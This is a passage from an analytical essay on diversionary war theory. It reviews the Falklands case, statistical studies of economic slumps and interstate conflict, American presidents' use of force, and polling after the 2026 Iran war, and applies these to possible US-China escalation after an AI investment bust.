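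So the demonstration did not cause the invasion. The economy could still have been a cause, because it had already collapsed in 1981, before Anaya gave his order. The junta could also have foreseen unrest and prepared for it.

Stronger evidence against diversion came from the archives. In 2012 the Argentine government declassified testimony that junta members and other officials had given in secret to the Rattenbach Commission, an inquiry held just after the war. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019), in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, used it to show that the junta had prepared no campaign to win over the public. The head of intelligence learned of the invasion only the night before, and the economy minister on the morning it happened. The officers' account of their own motives deserves some suspicion, because after a defeat they had good reason to present themselves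 as patriots rather than as men who had started a war to keep their jobs. But if the junta wanted to rally the public, it is hard to explain why it did not tell the people who could have organised the effort.

Schenoni and colleagues also point out that the junta had behaved aggressively when it was popular. In December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the football World Cup, it sent forces to seize disputed islands from Chile. A storm stopped the operation, and the Pope then mediated. This weakens the claim that unpopularity was necessary for war. Yet in the same year the navy's commander formally proposed taking the Falklands, and the other two members of the junta voted against him. The economy may explain why the junta's position had changed by 1982, but talks with Britain had also stalled, and some historians think that General Leopoldo Galtieri accepted the navy's invasion plan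 in return for its support when he became president in December 1981. If so, he still used foreign policy to gain office, but to win over the navy's leaders rather than the public.

Schenoni and colleagues prefer an explanation based on decline. Argentina had fallen from the world's 8th-largest economy in 1960 to the 22nd-largest in 1980, and its schools taught that neighbours and foreign powers had taken its territory. Psychologists have found that people accept larger risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain. On this view, the junta gambled to win back something it felt Argentina had lost.

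The weakest point of the diversion reading is the value of p in the worked gamble. Anaya told the commission that "we could never win a war against Great Britain". If he believed that beforehand, p was close to zero and starting a war made no sense as a way to keep office. Diversion explains the seizure only if the junta expected Britain to accept it, or at least to negotiate. Galtieri's statement to his foreign minister a week before the landing that Argentina would never fight Britain is evidence that it did. But several intelligence reports had warned of a military response, and military planners had told the junta to prepare to defend the islands.

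The month after the landing fits Downs and Rocke's original idea better. Once crowds had celebrated the landing and the British fleet had sailed, the junta could expect a humiliating withdrawal to threaten its rule. Margaret Thatcher and the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought it had trapped itself in this way. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen disagree, arguing that the junta could have gained credit at home from a negotiated deal. They note that an admiral was telling his troops in mid-April to expect one.

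Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, examined the Falklands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus because they should be easy cases for the theory of diversionary war, and found surprisingly little support in either. In the Falklands, the junta's hopes of a boost at home probably made an existing plan more attractive. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen accept that the junta may have made some such calculation, but do not think it was decisive.

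### Rallies fade and publics notice

A common objection to diversion theory is that a rally fades too soon to be useful. Levy noted that enthusiasm for a war can fall quickly if the fighting becomes long and costly. A short rally is less of a problem for a leader who expects a coup or a vote within weeks. An American president who provoked a crisis in early 2028 could easily lose the benefit by November, so a motive based on the rally effect should be strongest shortly before the election, when voters would also be most suspicious.

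In *When Conflict is a Political Strategy*, Liporace (2021) models a public that is not distracted by conflict. People know why their leader has started one, but they tolerate policies they would otherwise resist because they also know that an uprising during the conflict would weaken the country against a dangerous enemy. She gives the example of Serbia under Slobodan Milošević, where mass protests returned after the war in Bosnia ended.

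Liporace's answer fits uprisings better than elections, because voting a president out does not weaken the army in the same way. So it would apply more to China than to the United States. People in either country are also less likely to dismiss a crisis as staged if they already care about the issue. Most Argentines, for example, believed the Falklands were theirs, whatever they thought of the junta.

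### Rivals can keep away or take advantage

A leader who wants a foreign conflict to distract from a slump may struggle to find an opponent. Other governments can read economic news, and if they think a foreign leader has a motive to pick a fight, they may make concessions or avoid provocations until the danger has passed. Political scientists call this strategic conflict avoidance. It could make diversion rare even if many leaders were tempted by it, and it would hide the temptation from researchers, because crises that rivals prevent don't appear in the data. Chiozza and Goemans (2004) criticised most studies for ignoring how a leader's motive to divert might change opponents' behaviour.

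*Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* (2005) offers qualified support for the idea that likely targets of the United States behave more cooperatively when the American economy is doing badly. But *Domestic Political Problems and Strategic Engagement* argues that very strong states, and states with domestic problems of their own, will not avoid a state that might use force to distract from trouble at home. China is very strong, and an American AI bust would probably hurt its exports and growth as well. Chinese leaders might therefore have less reason than most to avoid a confrontation with an American president, and might see one as useful themselves.

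A rival can also exploit a country's domestic trouble by attacking it, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that this has been more common than diversion. Levy considered the question unsettled. He pointed out that both can happen in the same conflict, because a foreign attack gives a struggling government a real enemy to unite people against. He cited revolutionary Iran, which Iraq invaded in 1980.

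### War can deepen the slump

Fighting costs money, disrupts trade and frightens investors, so a war might worsen the slump that the leader wanted people to forget. In the worked gamble, this would lower W, the leader's chance of keeping office after a victory. Suppose that unemployment kept rising during the war and W fell from 0.8 to 0.5. With an even chance of winning, the leader's chance of keeping office by fighting would be 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275. This is less than the 30% chance in peacetime, so the leader would stay at peace.

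Military spending can create jobs, and a short war against a weak opponent may do little economic damage, so the objection does not apply equally to every conflict. It is especially strong for the United States and China, because a war around Taiwan would cut off chips and trade that both economies need. Share prices would probably fall long before either side could claim victory. *Diversionary War*, Oakes's later book, concludes that conflict abroad is at best an ineffectual way to manage unrest. A war on this scale would be an especially bad way to do so, though leaders who expected it to be short might disagree.

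## What studies of many countries find about slumps and conflict

Oakes drew her conclusion from case studies, which show how a few governments reasoned but not how often slumps lead to conflict. Since the 1960s, political scientists have tried to measure that by comparing many countries over many years. Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder wrote in *War and the Reelection Motive* (2013) that "rarely has so much sustained attention yielded such inconsistent results". Researchers who do find an effect usually find it only in some kinds of state.

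### How researchers test the link

The simplest studies use a large table in which each row is one country in one year, called a country-year. One column records whether the country started a conflict that year, and others record its economic growth, inflation, or number of riots and strikes. The researcher checks whether countries started conflicts more often in years when their economies did badly.

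These studies usually measure conflict by counting militarized interstate disputes, because wars are too rare to analyse this way. A dispute is a threat, display or use of force by one state against another. The category is broad, covering both a government's threat to fire on a fishing boat and the invasion of a neighbouring country.

Many researchers study pairs of states instead of single countries so that they can take account of both sides, and they enter each pair twice. For 2009, one row would record whether the United States started a dispute with China, and another whether China started one with the United States. Most pairs of states have no means of fighting each other, so researchers often keep only neighbours and pairs that include a major power.

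The remaining columns are controls, other things that might explain a dispute, such as distance, military strength and type of government. They matter because a slump and a dispute can have a common cause. A country in a civil war often has both a shrinking economy and clashes on its borders, so leaving the civil war out of a study would make the economy look like the cause of the clashes. Zeigler and colleagues cite research by the economists Blomberg and Hess in which recessions made conflict abroad substantially more likely, but only in countries that already had a conflict at home, such as ethnic fighting. Neither the United States nor China has a domestic conflict on that scale.

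### Democracies and autocracies

Oneal and Tir (2006), in *Does the diversionary use of force threaten the democratic peace?*, studied disputes between pairs of states from 1921 to 2001, counting only those in which someone died to exclude empty threats. Weak growth made a democracy more likely to start such a dispute, but made no difference for an autocracy. The "democratic peace" is the observation that democracies almost never fight each other. They concluded that slumps do not threaten it much, because growth bad enough to cause a war between democracies is rare.

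If this pattern holds for the AI rivalry, an American slump is more dangerous than a Chinese one. Pickering and Kisangani (2009), in *The Dividends of Diversion*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used data on 140 countries from 1950 to 1996 and counted foreign military interventions instead of disputes. They also allowed for interventions affecting the economy and unrest at home, as well as the reverse. They found that mature democracies as a group were more likely than non-democracies to use force as a diversion, and more likely to benefit from it politically and economically.

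Pickering and Kisangani's finding on the benefits of diversionary war conflicts with Oakes's. Butler, a US Air Force major who reviewed Oakes's book, noted that diversionary war increased unrest in the long run in its historical examples. Both findings could be right, because Oakes's best-known case is a military dictatorship that lost its war, whereas Pickering and Kisangani found the benefits mainly in mature democracies, which can often choose weak opponents. A victorious intervention in a small country is weak evidence of what an American president would gain from a confrontation with China.

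Other researchers disagree about which governments use conflict abroad to divert attention from problems at home. Pickering and Kisangani list Gelpi and Davies among those who found that democracies do it more often, and Enterline and Gleditsch, Mitchell and Prins, and Miller among those who found the opposite. Heldt found no difference between types of government when the cause was economic hardship. *Democracy and Diversion* found the effect in industrialised democracies whose leaders lacked secure control of the legislature or their party, so averages for all democracies may hide large differences.

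### Elections and term limits

Zeigler and colleagues give the clearest figures on the size of the effect. They examined 48 democracies with term limits from 1976 to 2000, using 7,381 observations, each pairing a possible attacker with a possible target in a given year. They reasoned that if leaders start conflicts to win elections, a recession should make only those who can run again more likely to start one.

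The results fit that reasoning. On average, a democracy started a dispute with a given country in about 1% of years. A recession raised that rate by about 0.4 percentage points under leaders who could seek re-election and had no measurable effect under those who could not. Outside recessions, however, leaders in a final term were about one percentage point more likely than other leaders to start a dispute.

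These figures imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.4% in normal times and 0.8% in a recession for a leader who can run again. For a leader in a final term, the risk is about 1.4% in normal times and 1.3% in a recession. A recession therefore roughly doubles the risk for leaders who can run again, but their risk remains lower than that of final-term leaders.

These risks are for a single possible target. A government with 20 possible targets and a 0.4% risk with each has about an 8% chance of starting a dispute with at least one of them in a year. At 0.8% each, the chance is about 15%. A recession could therefore noticeably raise the chance that a government starts a dispute with some country, while barely changing the chance of a dispute with a particular rival.

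The estimate is also imprecise. Zeigler and colleagues put the recession effect between 0.07 and 0.9 points, and only about 74 of their 7,381 rows (1%) are disputes. Their main definition of a recession is broad, covering any year in which output is below its long-run trend, which can include a year of fast recovery after a crash. They got similar results when they counted only years in which the economy shrank.

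Trump is in his final term, so these results suggest that a recession before January 2029 would not make him more likely to start a dispute, and that he is more likely to start one than a president facing reelection. Zeigler and colleagues tested and rejected some scholars' argument that term limits matter less than this because constant polling and midterm elections give every president reasons to care about public opinion. Their sample has no autocracies among the possible attackers, so it gives no estimate for a Chinese leader.

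According to Zeigler and colleagues, Chiozza and Goemans's 2003 research found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose, which is harder to reconcile with diversion. A crisis also made leaders more likely to lose office, so an insecure leader has good reason to avoid one.

In their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans attributed the pattern to how leaders lose power. A leader who loses an election usually retires comfortably and has little to gain from a war that might go badly. A leader who expects a coup or revolution may face exile, prison or death, and has much less to lose by fighting. They supported this with more than 80 years of data on international conflict and a history of Central American leaders before 1918.

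In the worked gamble, a president's life after defeat is tolerable, so the choice depends on more than the chance of keeping office. An American slump would threaten a president with this milder kind of exit, whereas a Chinese leader ousted by Party rivals might face a harsher one.

### Targets and existing quarrels

In research published in 2017, Haynes found that leaders facing unrest avoid traditional adversaries and target stronger states. According to Peace Science Digest, he also found that they were slightly more likely to choose distant targets, and no more likely to choose states with opposed political interests. He measured unrest by riots, strikes and demonstrations. An AI investment bust might cost many people their savings but cause few of these, so his results may not apply to it. Fravel notes that statistical tests of the link between unrest and conflict have often contradicted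 one another.

Territory might be an exception, because people care about land they believe is theirs. In *Territorial Diversion*, Tir (2010) tested whether poor economic performance makes states more likely to start territorial conflicts, and Zeigler and colleagues describe the support he found as weak. His finding is still relevant to Taiwan, a territorial claim that Chinese governments have taught their citizens to care about for decades.

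*Contentious issues as opportunities for diversionary behavior* (2010) notes that most studies compare years with disputes to years without them, and examines whether leaders use force to settle quarrels they already have. A leader with an old quarrel does not need to invent a crisis, which makes a diversionary motive harder to detect. If China increased patrols around Kinmen during a slump, an analyst would have to separate the effect of the slump from that of a policy that began in 2024.

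### Wars that follow prosperity

Other scholars think good times are more dangerous. Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments go to war when they are optimistic about winning, and that prosperity encourages optimism and fills the treasury. A slump would then make war less likely, because it leaves leaders worried and short of money.

The best statistical evidence that economic growth raises the risk of violent conflict comes from *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict* (Boehmer 2010), which studied states around the world from 1875 to 1999. It found that slowdowns did not raise the risk. Growth in military spending did not raise it either, so the explanation is probably not that richer states buy more weapons. Boehmer thinks that several years of growth make leaders more willing to respond to a challenge and to escalate.

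Boehmer's result and Oneal and Tir's may be less contradictory than they look. Diversion theory is about who starts a dispute, while Boehmer's result is mostly about how far a dispute goes once it has begun. A slump could lead a government to start more small disputes and also to back down from them sooner. That would mean more tariffs and threats, and perhaps fewer blockades.

Boehmer and Sacko (2023), in *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, again found that growth makes war more likely. They also found that trade between two states, and general openness to trade, make it less likely. A global slump would therefore make war less likely by reducing the optimism that comes with growth, but more likely by reducing trade. If only one country had a slump, its rival would keep its optimism, and any opportunity the slump gave the rival would depend on more than growth rates.

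Growth can encourage war in other ways. The economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf argued that rising productivity has made war cheaper, so states fight more often even if they are no keener to (University of Warwick, *Wars steadily increase for over a century, fed by more borders*, 2011). *Economics and Conflict* (Schneider 2010, updated 2023), a review, describes a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which trade makes peace more valuable but also increases the prize that a conqueror could seize. TSMC's factories are an obvious example, although a war could easily destroy them.

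### After the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis of 2008 was the largest test of these theories since the Second World War. World trade fell by more than a tenth in 2009, and unemployment rose sharply in many rich countries. If slumps commonly led to war, the following years should have been violent.

Conflict between states did not increase. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that international institutions had prevented another Great Depression, pointed to the Global Peace Index, a yearly ranking of countries by violence. The index showed the world about as peaceful in 2012 as in 2007, and violence between states had declined. *Understanding Conflict Trends* (Watts, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the US Army, likewise found that the number of conflicts had fallen since the Cold War and that few of those that remained were between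 states. It left open whether this change was permanent.

Several recent wars fit the prosperity theory better. Russia attacked Georgia in August 2008, just after oil prices peaked and weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Russia's economy grew by more than 5% in 2021, the year before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States was not in recession when it began striking Iran in February 2026. An analyst who watched only for slumps would have missed all three wars, though a few cases cannot establish a rule, and each war had causes that had little to do with growth.

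The calm after 2008 may also have depended on government policy. The United States and China both launched large stimulus programmes, and the G20 group of large economies promised to resist protectionism. Neither the United States nor China then saw the other's technology companies as a security threat. In a slump in 2027 or 2028, the two countries would already have tariffs and chip controls in place, and their trade truce may have expired. Cooperation would be harder, and an AI bust would bring the dispute over chips into the economic negotiations.

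### How financial crises change who governs

A financial crisis can also affect foreign policy years later, by changing who is in power. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), the economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% of the vote would typically rise to 13%. Governments also lost seats, parliaments became more divided and street protests became more frequent.

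Funke and colleagues found no similar change after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not involve a financial crisis. This may be because people blame a banking crisis on bankers and the politicians who bail them out, whereas an ordinary recession has no obvious culprit.

The type of slump would therefore matter as much as its depth for the AI rivalry. Most forecasters expect an AI investment bust to resemble the dotcom crash, which on this evidence would change politics little. The effect could be larger if hidden debts spread the losses to banks. Even if the banks survived, voters might treat a rescue of AI companies like a bank rescue, since both involve public money and very rich companies.

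Funke and colleagues did not test whether far-right votes lead to conflict. A far-right government may be more hostile to China, or it may want to spend less on defending distant places such as Taiwan. The 1930s show how bad the outcome can be. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after a depression and a banking crisis. Hitler started a world war seven years later, in 1939, but that depended on much besides the economy.

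A crisis in China could not affect politics through elections, but it could still strengthen one group of officials against another. Funke and colleagues studied democracies, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

### Why the results conflict

Researchers define recession differently. In an influential study of American presidents, the economists Hess and Orphanides counted a year as a recession if output had grown less than average the year before. Zeigler and colleagues objected that this does not match any usual definition, and that one unusually good year can raise the average enough that ordinary years count as recessions. Under this rule, both the United States and China would be in recession today, though neither would be if the rule required output to shrink. The IMF expects American growth of 2.3% in 2026, against a post-war average of about 3%, and China's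 4.5% is far below its average since the 1980s.

The studies also measure different outcomes, such as threats, fatal clashes and invasions. These have different causes, and a slump might encourage threats while discouraging invasions. The periods studied vary too, and studies that end in the 1990s mostly cover the Cold War.

Reverse causation, in which the conflict harms the economy, is harder to fix. Researchers often compare this year's disputes with last year's growth, because a dispute cannot affect a year that has already ended. But investors react to a quarrel before anyone uses force, so last year's growth may reflect this year's dispute. Pickering and Kisangani's method handles this better by estimating the effects of the economy on conflict and of conflict on the economy together, though it relies on earlier values of each variable to separate them. Schneider recommends data for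 shorter periods. Annual data cannot show that the American chip rule of November 2026 came a day before the fall in share prices.

Strategic conflict avoidance can also hide a real effect of slumps. Suppose leaders would start 10 disputes in 1,000 normal years and try to start 20 in 1,000 slump years. If rivals notice and avoid half of those 20, a researcher would count 10 disputes in each set of years and conclude that slumps have no effect.

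Publication habits probably exaggerate the effects that remain. Journals prefer papers that report an effect, and researchers can test for one in many ways. With three definitions of a recession, two kinds of conflict and two types of government, there are 12 possible tests. Even if slumps had no effect, the chance that at least one of 12 independent tests would pass the usual 5% threshold is about 46%. A researcher who runs them all and reports only the one that passed may mislead readers while acting in good faith.

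The best remedy is to study slumps that politics did not cause. In 2004, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti did this for civil wars, using rainfall data from 41 African countries. They argued that drought reduces farm output but does not otherwise start wars, so any rise in conflict after a drought probably comes from the economy. They found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by about half.

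Research since 2020 has applied such designs mostly to violence within countries, and the evidence on disputes between states still relies largely on statistical controls. Rainfall can't be used to study slumps in the United States or China because farming is too small a part of their economies. Changes in world oil prices or foreign interest rates might work better, but they also affect rivals. An AI bust that began because customers stopped paying for AI would be close to an ideal test because its cause would be commercial, but it would be only a single case.

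### Doubling a small risk

Suppose slumps double the risk of war. If the chance of war between the United States and China is 0.1% in a normal year, it would be 0.2% in a slump year. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and many analysts would choose a higher figure. At 1%, a slump would raise the risk to 2%, which is more worrying but still leaves peace very likely.

Most wars would still begin outside slumps, even though war would be twice as likely in a slump year, because normal years are more common. If such a rivalry lasted 7,000 years, with a slump in one year out of seven, two wars would start in the 1,000 slump years and six in the 6,000 normal years.

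The same numbers show why researchers struggle to settle the question. If slumps had no effect, there would be one war on average in the 1,000 slump years, and two or more about a quarter of the time by chance. A researcher with 7,000 years of data therefore could not tell a doubled risk from luck, and the United States and China have fewer than 80 years of data because the People's Republic was founded in 1949.

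A small increase in the risk can still be worth preventing. If a war would cost the world $10 trillion, an extra 0.1% chance of war each year has an expected cost of $10 billion a year, before counting the deaths. It would be reasonable to spend a good deal on crisis hotlines to reduce that risk.

Doubling the odds can make a larger difference for lesser forms of escalation. If an event, perhaps a collision between patrol ships, has a 20% chance in a normal year, doubling its odds from one to four to two to four raises that chance to 33%. If a new trade control already has an 80% chance, doubling its odds raises the chance only to 89%. A slump that doubled the odds would therefore change the forecast most for events that are neither rare nor routine.

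### From many countries to two nuclear powers

The samples contain few pairs of states like the United States and China. Most of the data end by 2001, when China's economy was much smaller than America's and China's navy could do little far from its coast. Most disputes also involved at least one state without nuclear weapons, so one side could win a war without risking a nuclear attack from the other.

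Nuclear weapons make a deliberate war much less attractive to a leader in trouble, because the leader's own capital city could be destroyed. They may do less to prevent small clashes. If both governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war over a minor incident, each may feel freer to provoke such an incident, which scholars call the stability-instability paradox. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, although both sides had nuclear weapons in each case. Findings about minor disputes may therefore apply to the United States and China better than findings about war.

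The United States and China also differ in wealth. Boehmer and Sobek (2005), in *Violent Adolescence*, studied all states from 1870 to 1992 and found that those at a middle level of development were the most likely to start and join militarized conflicts, including conflicts over territory. Very poor states lack the means to fight, and rich ones have more to lose. The United States is well past the middle stage, while China's income per person is near the border between middle and high. If the pattern still holds, China would become less prone to conflict as it grows richer, and a long slump would delay that change.

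## How US presidents have acted in hard times

Researchers have studied American presidents more closely than any other leaders, partly because there are good records of both the US economy and when presidents sent forces abroad. Studying one country also avoids many of the differences between states that complicate larger comparisons, but the findings still conflict.

### Studies of American uses of force

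The modern debate began with Ostrom and Job (1986), *The President and the Political Use of Force*, which estimated how likely a president was to use force in a given quarter. It drew on Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan's list of 215 occasions between 1946 and 1975 when the United States used its armed forces for political ends without going to war, for example by moving an aircraft carrier towards a crisis. Ostrom and Job argued that a president cannot weigh everything, so he follows a simple rule based on a few indicators of danger abroad, politics at home and his own standing. They found that all of these mattered, but domestic politics influenced the decision more than conditions abroad.

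That result challenged the view that states use force mainly in response to threats. James and Oneal (1991), in *The Influence of Domestic and International Politics*, tested whether it came from a crude measure of foreign danger. They added a measure of the severity of international crises at the time and still found that domestic politics influenced presidents.

In *War Politics*, Hess and Orphanides (1995) linked US conflicts to the economy and re-election. They found that the United States started foreign conflicts significantly more often after a recession began in a president's first term than at other times. They estimated that between 1953 and 1988, the chance of a new or escalated conflict was more than 60% in years when a first-term president faced a weak economy, compared with about 30% in other years.

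Their explanation is a version of the competence argument. Voters care about how well a president can manage the economy and conduct a war, according to Marginal Revolution's *War Politics* (2004), a blog post about the paper. Suppose voters expect a challenger to score 50 on each, for a total of 100. Without a war, they also give the president the average 50 for conducting one. If he scores 60 on the economy, he wins with 110. If he scores 40, he loses with 90. A war would reveal his true ability to conduct one. If he is equally likely to score 70 or 30 on that, the president with the bad economy has an even chance of reaching 110 and keeping his job. The president with the good economy would be foolish to take the same risk.

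*Economic Conditions, Elections, and the Magnitude of Foreign Conflicts* (Hess and Orphanides, 2001) models leaders who care somewhat about the country, not only about re-election, and who can choose how large a conflict to start. In this model, recessions may lead only to fairly small conflicts. American data from the Cold War fitted the model.

Other researchers found little or no effect. Meernik's doctoral dissertation, *Presidential Decision Making and the Political Use of Military Force* (1991), assembled 412 international crises in which a president could be assumed to have considered using force. In 1996 he and Richard Waterman used the same approach in *The Myth of the Diversionary Use of Force by American Presidents* and found little evidence that domestic conditions influenced the decision. Joanne Gowa's *Politics at the Water's Edge* (1998) examined American involvement in militarized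 disputes from 1870 to 1992. She found that changes in American power and the two world wars affected involvement, but the business cycle, the election calendar and the party in power did not.

### Why similar data gave different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Ostrom and Job asked whether a president used force in a given period, and Meernik asked whether he used force in a given crisis. Suppose ten good years contain 30 crises, ten bad years contain 50, and the president uses force in half the crises in both periods. He then uses force 1.5 times a year in good times and 2.5 times a year in bad times, so the economy seems to matter if researchers count by year. It seems not to matter if they count by crisis, because he is equally likely to use force in each one.

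Whether this hypothetical president is diverting depends on why the bad years had more crises. If he provoked them, studying crises one at a time, as Meernik does, would miss the diversion. If the world became more dangerous, as it did when the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the oil embargo damaged the American economy, counting by year would suggest diversion where there was none. Meernik's method is therefore better than yearly counts for learning how presidents respond to crises they did not provoke, but worse for learning whether they provoke them.

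The period studied also matters. Gowa's data include decades when the United States had a small army and no polling, which could hide an effect that existed only in the Cold War. The Cold War studies cover few recessions and few presidents (the United States has had only 14 since 1945), so one unusually aggressive or cautious president can change the result.

### Hostile words

A president who wants to blame foreigners for a bad economy can simply criticise them. Carter (2020), in *Diversionary cheap talk*, studied this using 50,000 American foreign policy events extracted from 1.3 million *New York Times* articles. She measured hard times by the misery index, which adds the unemployment rate to the inflation rate. Between 1945 and 2010, presidents criticised foreign countries more when the index rose, and they targeted historical rivals. Democratic presidents did this most often and gained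 most from it. Carter attributes this to the voters they needed to win over, who liked a tough foreign policy and already expected one from Republicans.

Relying on newspaper records is a weakness, since editors may give more space to foreign quarrels when readers are anxious. But the finding could explain why studies of military force disagree so much. If presidents can mostly satisfy the demand for a scapegoat with speeches, they will rarely need to use force, and the effect of hard times on military action will be small and hard to detect.

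An AI investment bust might not raise the misery index much. If unemployment rose by three points and weak demand cut inflation by two, the index would rise by only one. An oil shock can raise both unemployment and inflation. With inflation at 3.8%, the US rate in spring 2026, and unemployment at about 4%, the index is about 8, compared with more than 20 in 1980. Trump is also a Republican, so Carter's findings suggest he would have less to gain from this kind of talk than a Democrat, though he may not behave like the average Republican president.

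Hostile talk is the mildest form of escalation, but more of it makes real warnings harder to recognise. Suppose a president normally threatens serious action against China ten times in a given period and means it five times. In a slump he makes 20 threats and still means only five. Chinese officials who had noticed the pattern would be right to dismiss most of the threats, and could easily dismiss one about Taiwan that he intended to carry out. Speeches can also create pressure to act, because a president who has spent months blaming China for lost jobs looks weak if he does nothing. New export controls or tariffs would be the easiest way to look consistent.

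### The missing rally in the Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is a recent test of whether conflict helps a president at home. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews American polls from its first two months. In the *New York Times* average, Trump's approval was 41% just before the strikes and 39% on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. In mid-August it was five points lower than before the war.

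The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which usually gives Trump lower figures than the average, shows the same absence of a rally.

| Poll in 2026 | Approve of Trump |
|---|---|
| 18–23 February, before the strikes | 40% |
| 28 February–1 March, as the strikes began | 39% |
| Mid-March | 40% |
| 20–23 March | 36% |
| Late April | 34% |
| May | 36% |
| June | 34% |
| Early October | 32% |
| 16–19 October | 31% |

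The Jerusalem Post and Good Morning America reported the February and March figures, and Reuters' *Americans think Trump failed on Iran as approval hits term low* (2026) reported the June figure. The October figure was the lowest of either of his terms, according to Lange (2026) in *Trump approval falls to record low of 31% as midterms near*. The margin of error is about three points, so a change of one or two points between consecutive polls means little, but the nine-point fall from February to October is much larger.

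The war may not have caused all of the decline in approval. Ramsay and Gallagher note that new tariffs and violent immigration enforcement were also unpopular. In the *Times* average, approval fell from 50% to 41% in the 13 months before the war, or about 0.7 points a month, and then by about 0.9 points a month until mid-August. The war clearly did not reverse the decline, and it may have sped it up only slightly.

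Later polls show that any rise in Trump's approval around the time of the strikes soon disappeared. Some of his supporters did see a rally, and Miller (2026) argued in *The Rally Around The Flag Effect Has President Trump's Approval Rising* on 10 March that approval was climbing. But the two weeks she considered also included his State of the Union address on 24 February, which could explain a small rise. Morning Consult polling reported by Yokley found approval unchanged on the day of the strikes.

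Earlier rallies were much larger. President Jimmy Carter's approval rating rose 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and President George W. Bush's rose 39 points after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such jumps are less common than Levy's review of the older research suggested. Morris (2026), a polling analyst, counted only a handful of clear ones since the Second World War.

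Professor Erin Hurley, in an analysis published by Georgetown University, attributed weak public support for the Iran war to Trump's failure to prepare Americans for it. President George H. W. Bush spent months building a coalition and trying diplomacy before the 1991 Gulf War, but Trump did neither. Rallies around a president also depend on support from politicians in both parties, and Democrats opposed this war almost unanimously. Only a quarter of Americans believed Iran was an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026).

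The war also hurt Americans' household budgets. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil rose above $100 a barrel. Brookings reported that consumer prices were rising at their fastest rate in three years, which wiped out a year of gains in real wages. The Jerusalem Post reported that 63% of Americans said in May that petrol prices had hurt their household finances, up from 55% in mid-March. By late April, 60% thought the war had made a recession more likely.

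### Whether the strikes were a diversion

People who suspect a domestic motive can point out that the strikes on Iran began three days before the first midterm primaries, when the president was unpopular and his party was in danger of losing Congress. They can also point out that the administration said it had to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, after claiming that American bombing in June 2025 had already "obliterated" the Iranian nuclear programme.

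Strategic motives could also explain the war. The administration may have believed Iran was rebuilding the programme, or seen a chance to kill the country's leaders and bring down a hostile government. Some critics of the war argue that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, persuaded Trump to start it. A president can have several of these motives at once, and a weak public case for a war does not prove that he had a hidden motive.

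Timing alone cannot show whether a president used force to distract from trouble at home, because some awkward event is nearly always close. If a year had five such events, perhaps a primary, an election, a budget fight, a scandal and a big speech, and they were spread evenly, about 300 days would fall within 30 days of one of them. In August 1998 President Bill Clinton ordered missile strikes on al-Qaeda targets three days after he admitted an affair with Monica Lewinsky, and many people assumed that the two were connected. Clinton's advisers later told the 9/11 Commission that they had considered only national security, and the commission found no reason to doubt them.

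Better evidence would show when planning began, who took part and whether anyone discussed the political benefits. For the Falklands, that evidence took 30 years to appear. The lack of preparation is some evidence against diversion, as it is in the Argentine case, though Trump may have expected a quick victory to produce a rally even without preparation. The absence of a rally does not help to choose between these explanations, since leaders can start a war for domestic reasons and misjudge the result.

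### After the 2026 midterms

Trump's party lost the midterm elections in November. The Associated Press called both chambers of Congress for the Democrats, who won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Mesa named the war and high prices among the main causes. By 4 December, the Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races undecided (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*).

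The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, still cannot easily stop a war. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, is supposed to end military action after 60 days unless Congress approves it. The House voted against the Iran war by 215 to 208 before the midterms, but a president can veto such a measure. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and up to 13 Republican senators. Congress has more power over money. The administration considered asking for an extra $200 billion for the military but dropped the idea, and a Democratic House could refuse a similar request without Republican votes.

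These limits apply mostly to long and expensive wars. A president can order a few days of air strikes before Congress has time to react, and he can tighten export controls without a vote. If he wanted a confrontation during a slump, quick or non-military steps would be the easiest. Criticism from his opponents in Congress might also encourage foreign rivals. Between 1949 and 2001, other states were more likely to start incidents with the United States when members of Congress criticised the president's foreign policy.

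Trump has little electoral reason to gamble. Hess and Orphanides found their effect in first terms, which agrees with the term-limits study by Zeigler and colleagues. He might still want to help his party in 2028, but voters who rallied behind him would not necessarily support its candidate. The war has also been awkward for one possible candidate, Vice President JD Vance, who opposed starting it and then had to defend it. A president in his final term also doesn't have to fear losing votes, so the midterms should worry Republicans in Congress and the next president more than Trump.

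### China and weaker opponents

If recessions lead mainly to small conflicts, as Hess and Orphanides's later results suggest, China is an unlikely target. Even Iran, a much weaker state, raised prices for American consumers within weeks. China could do far more damage to the American economy and to AI companies already weakened by a slump.

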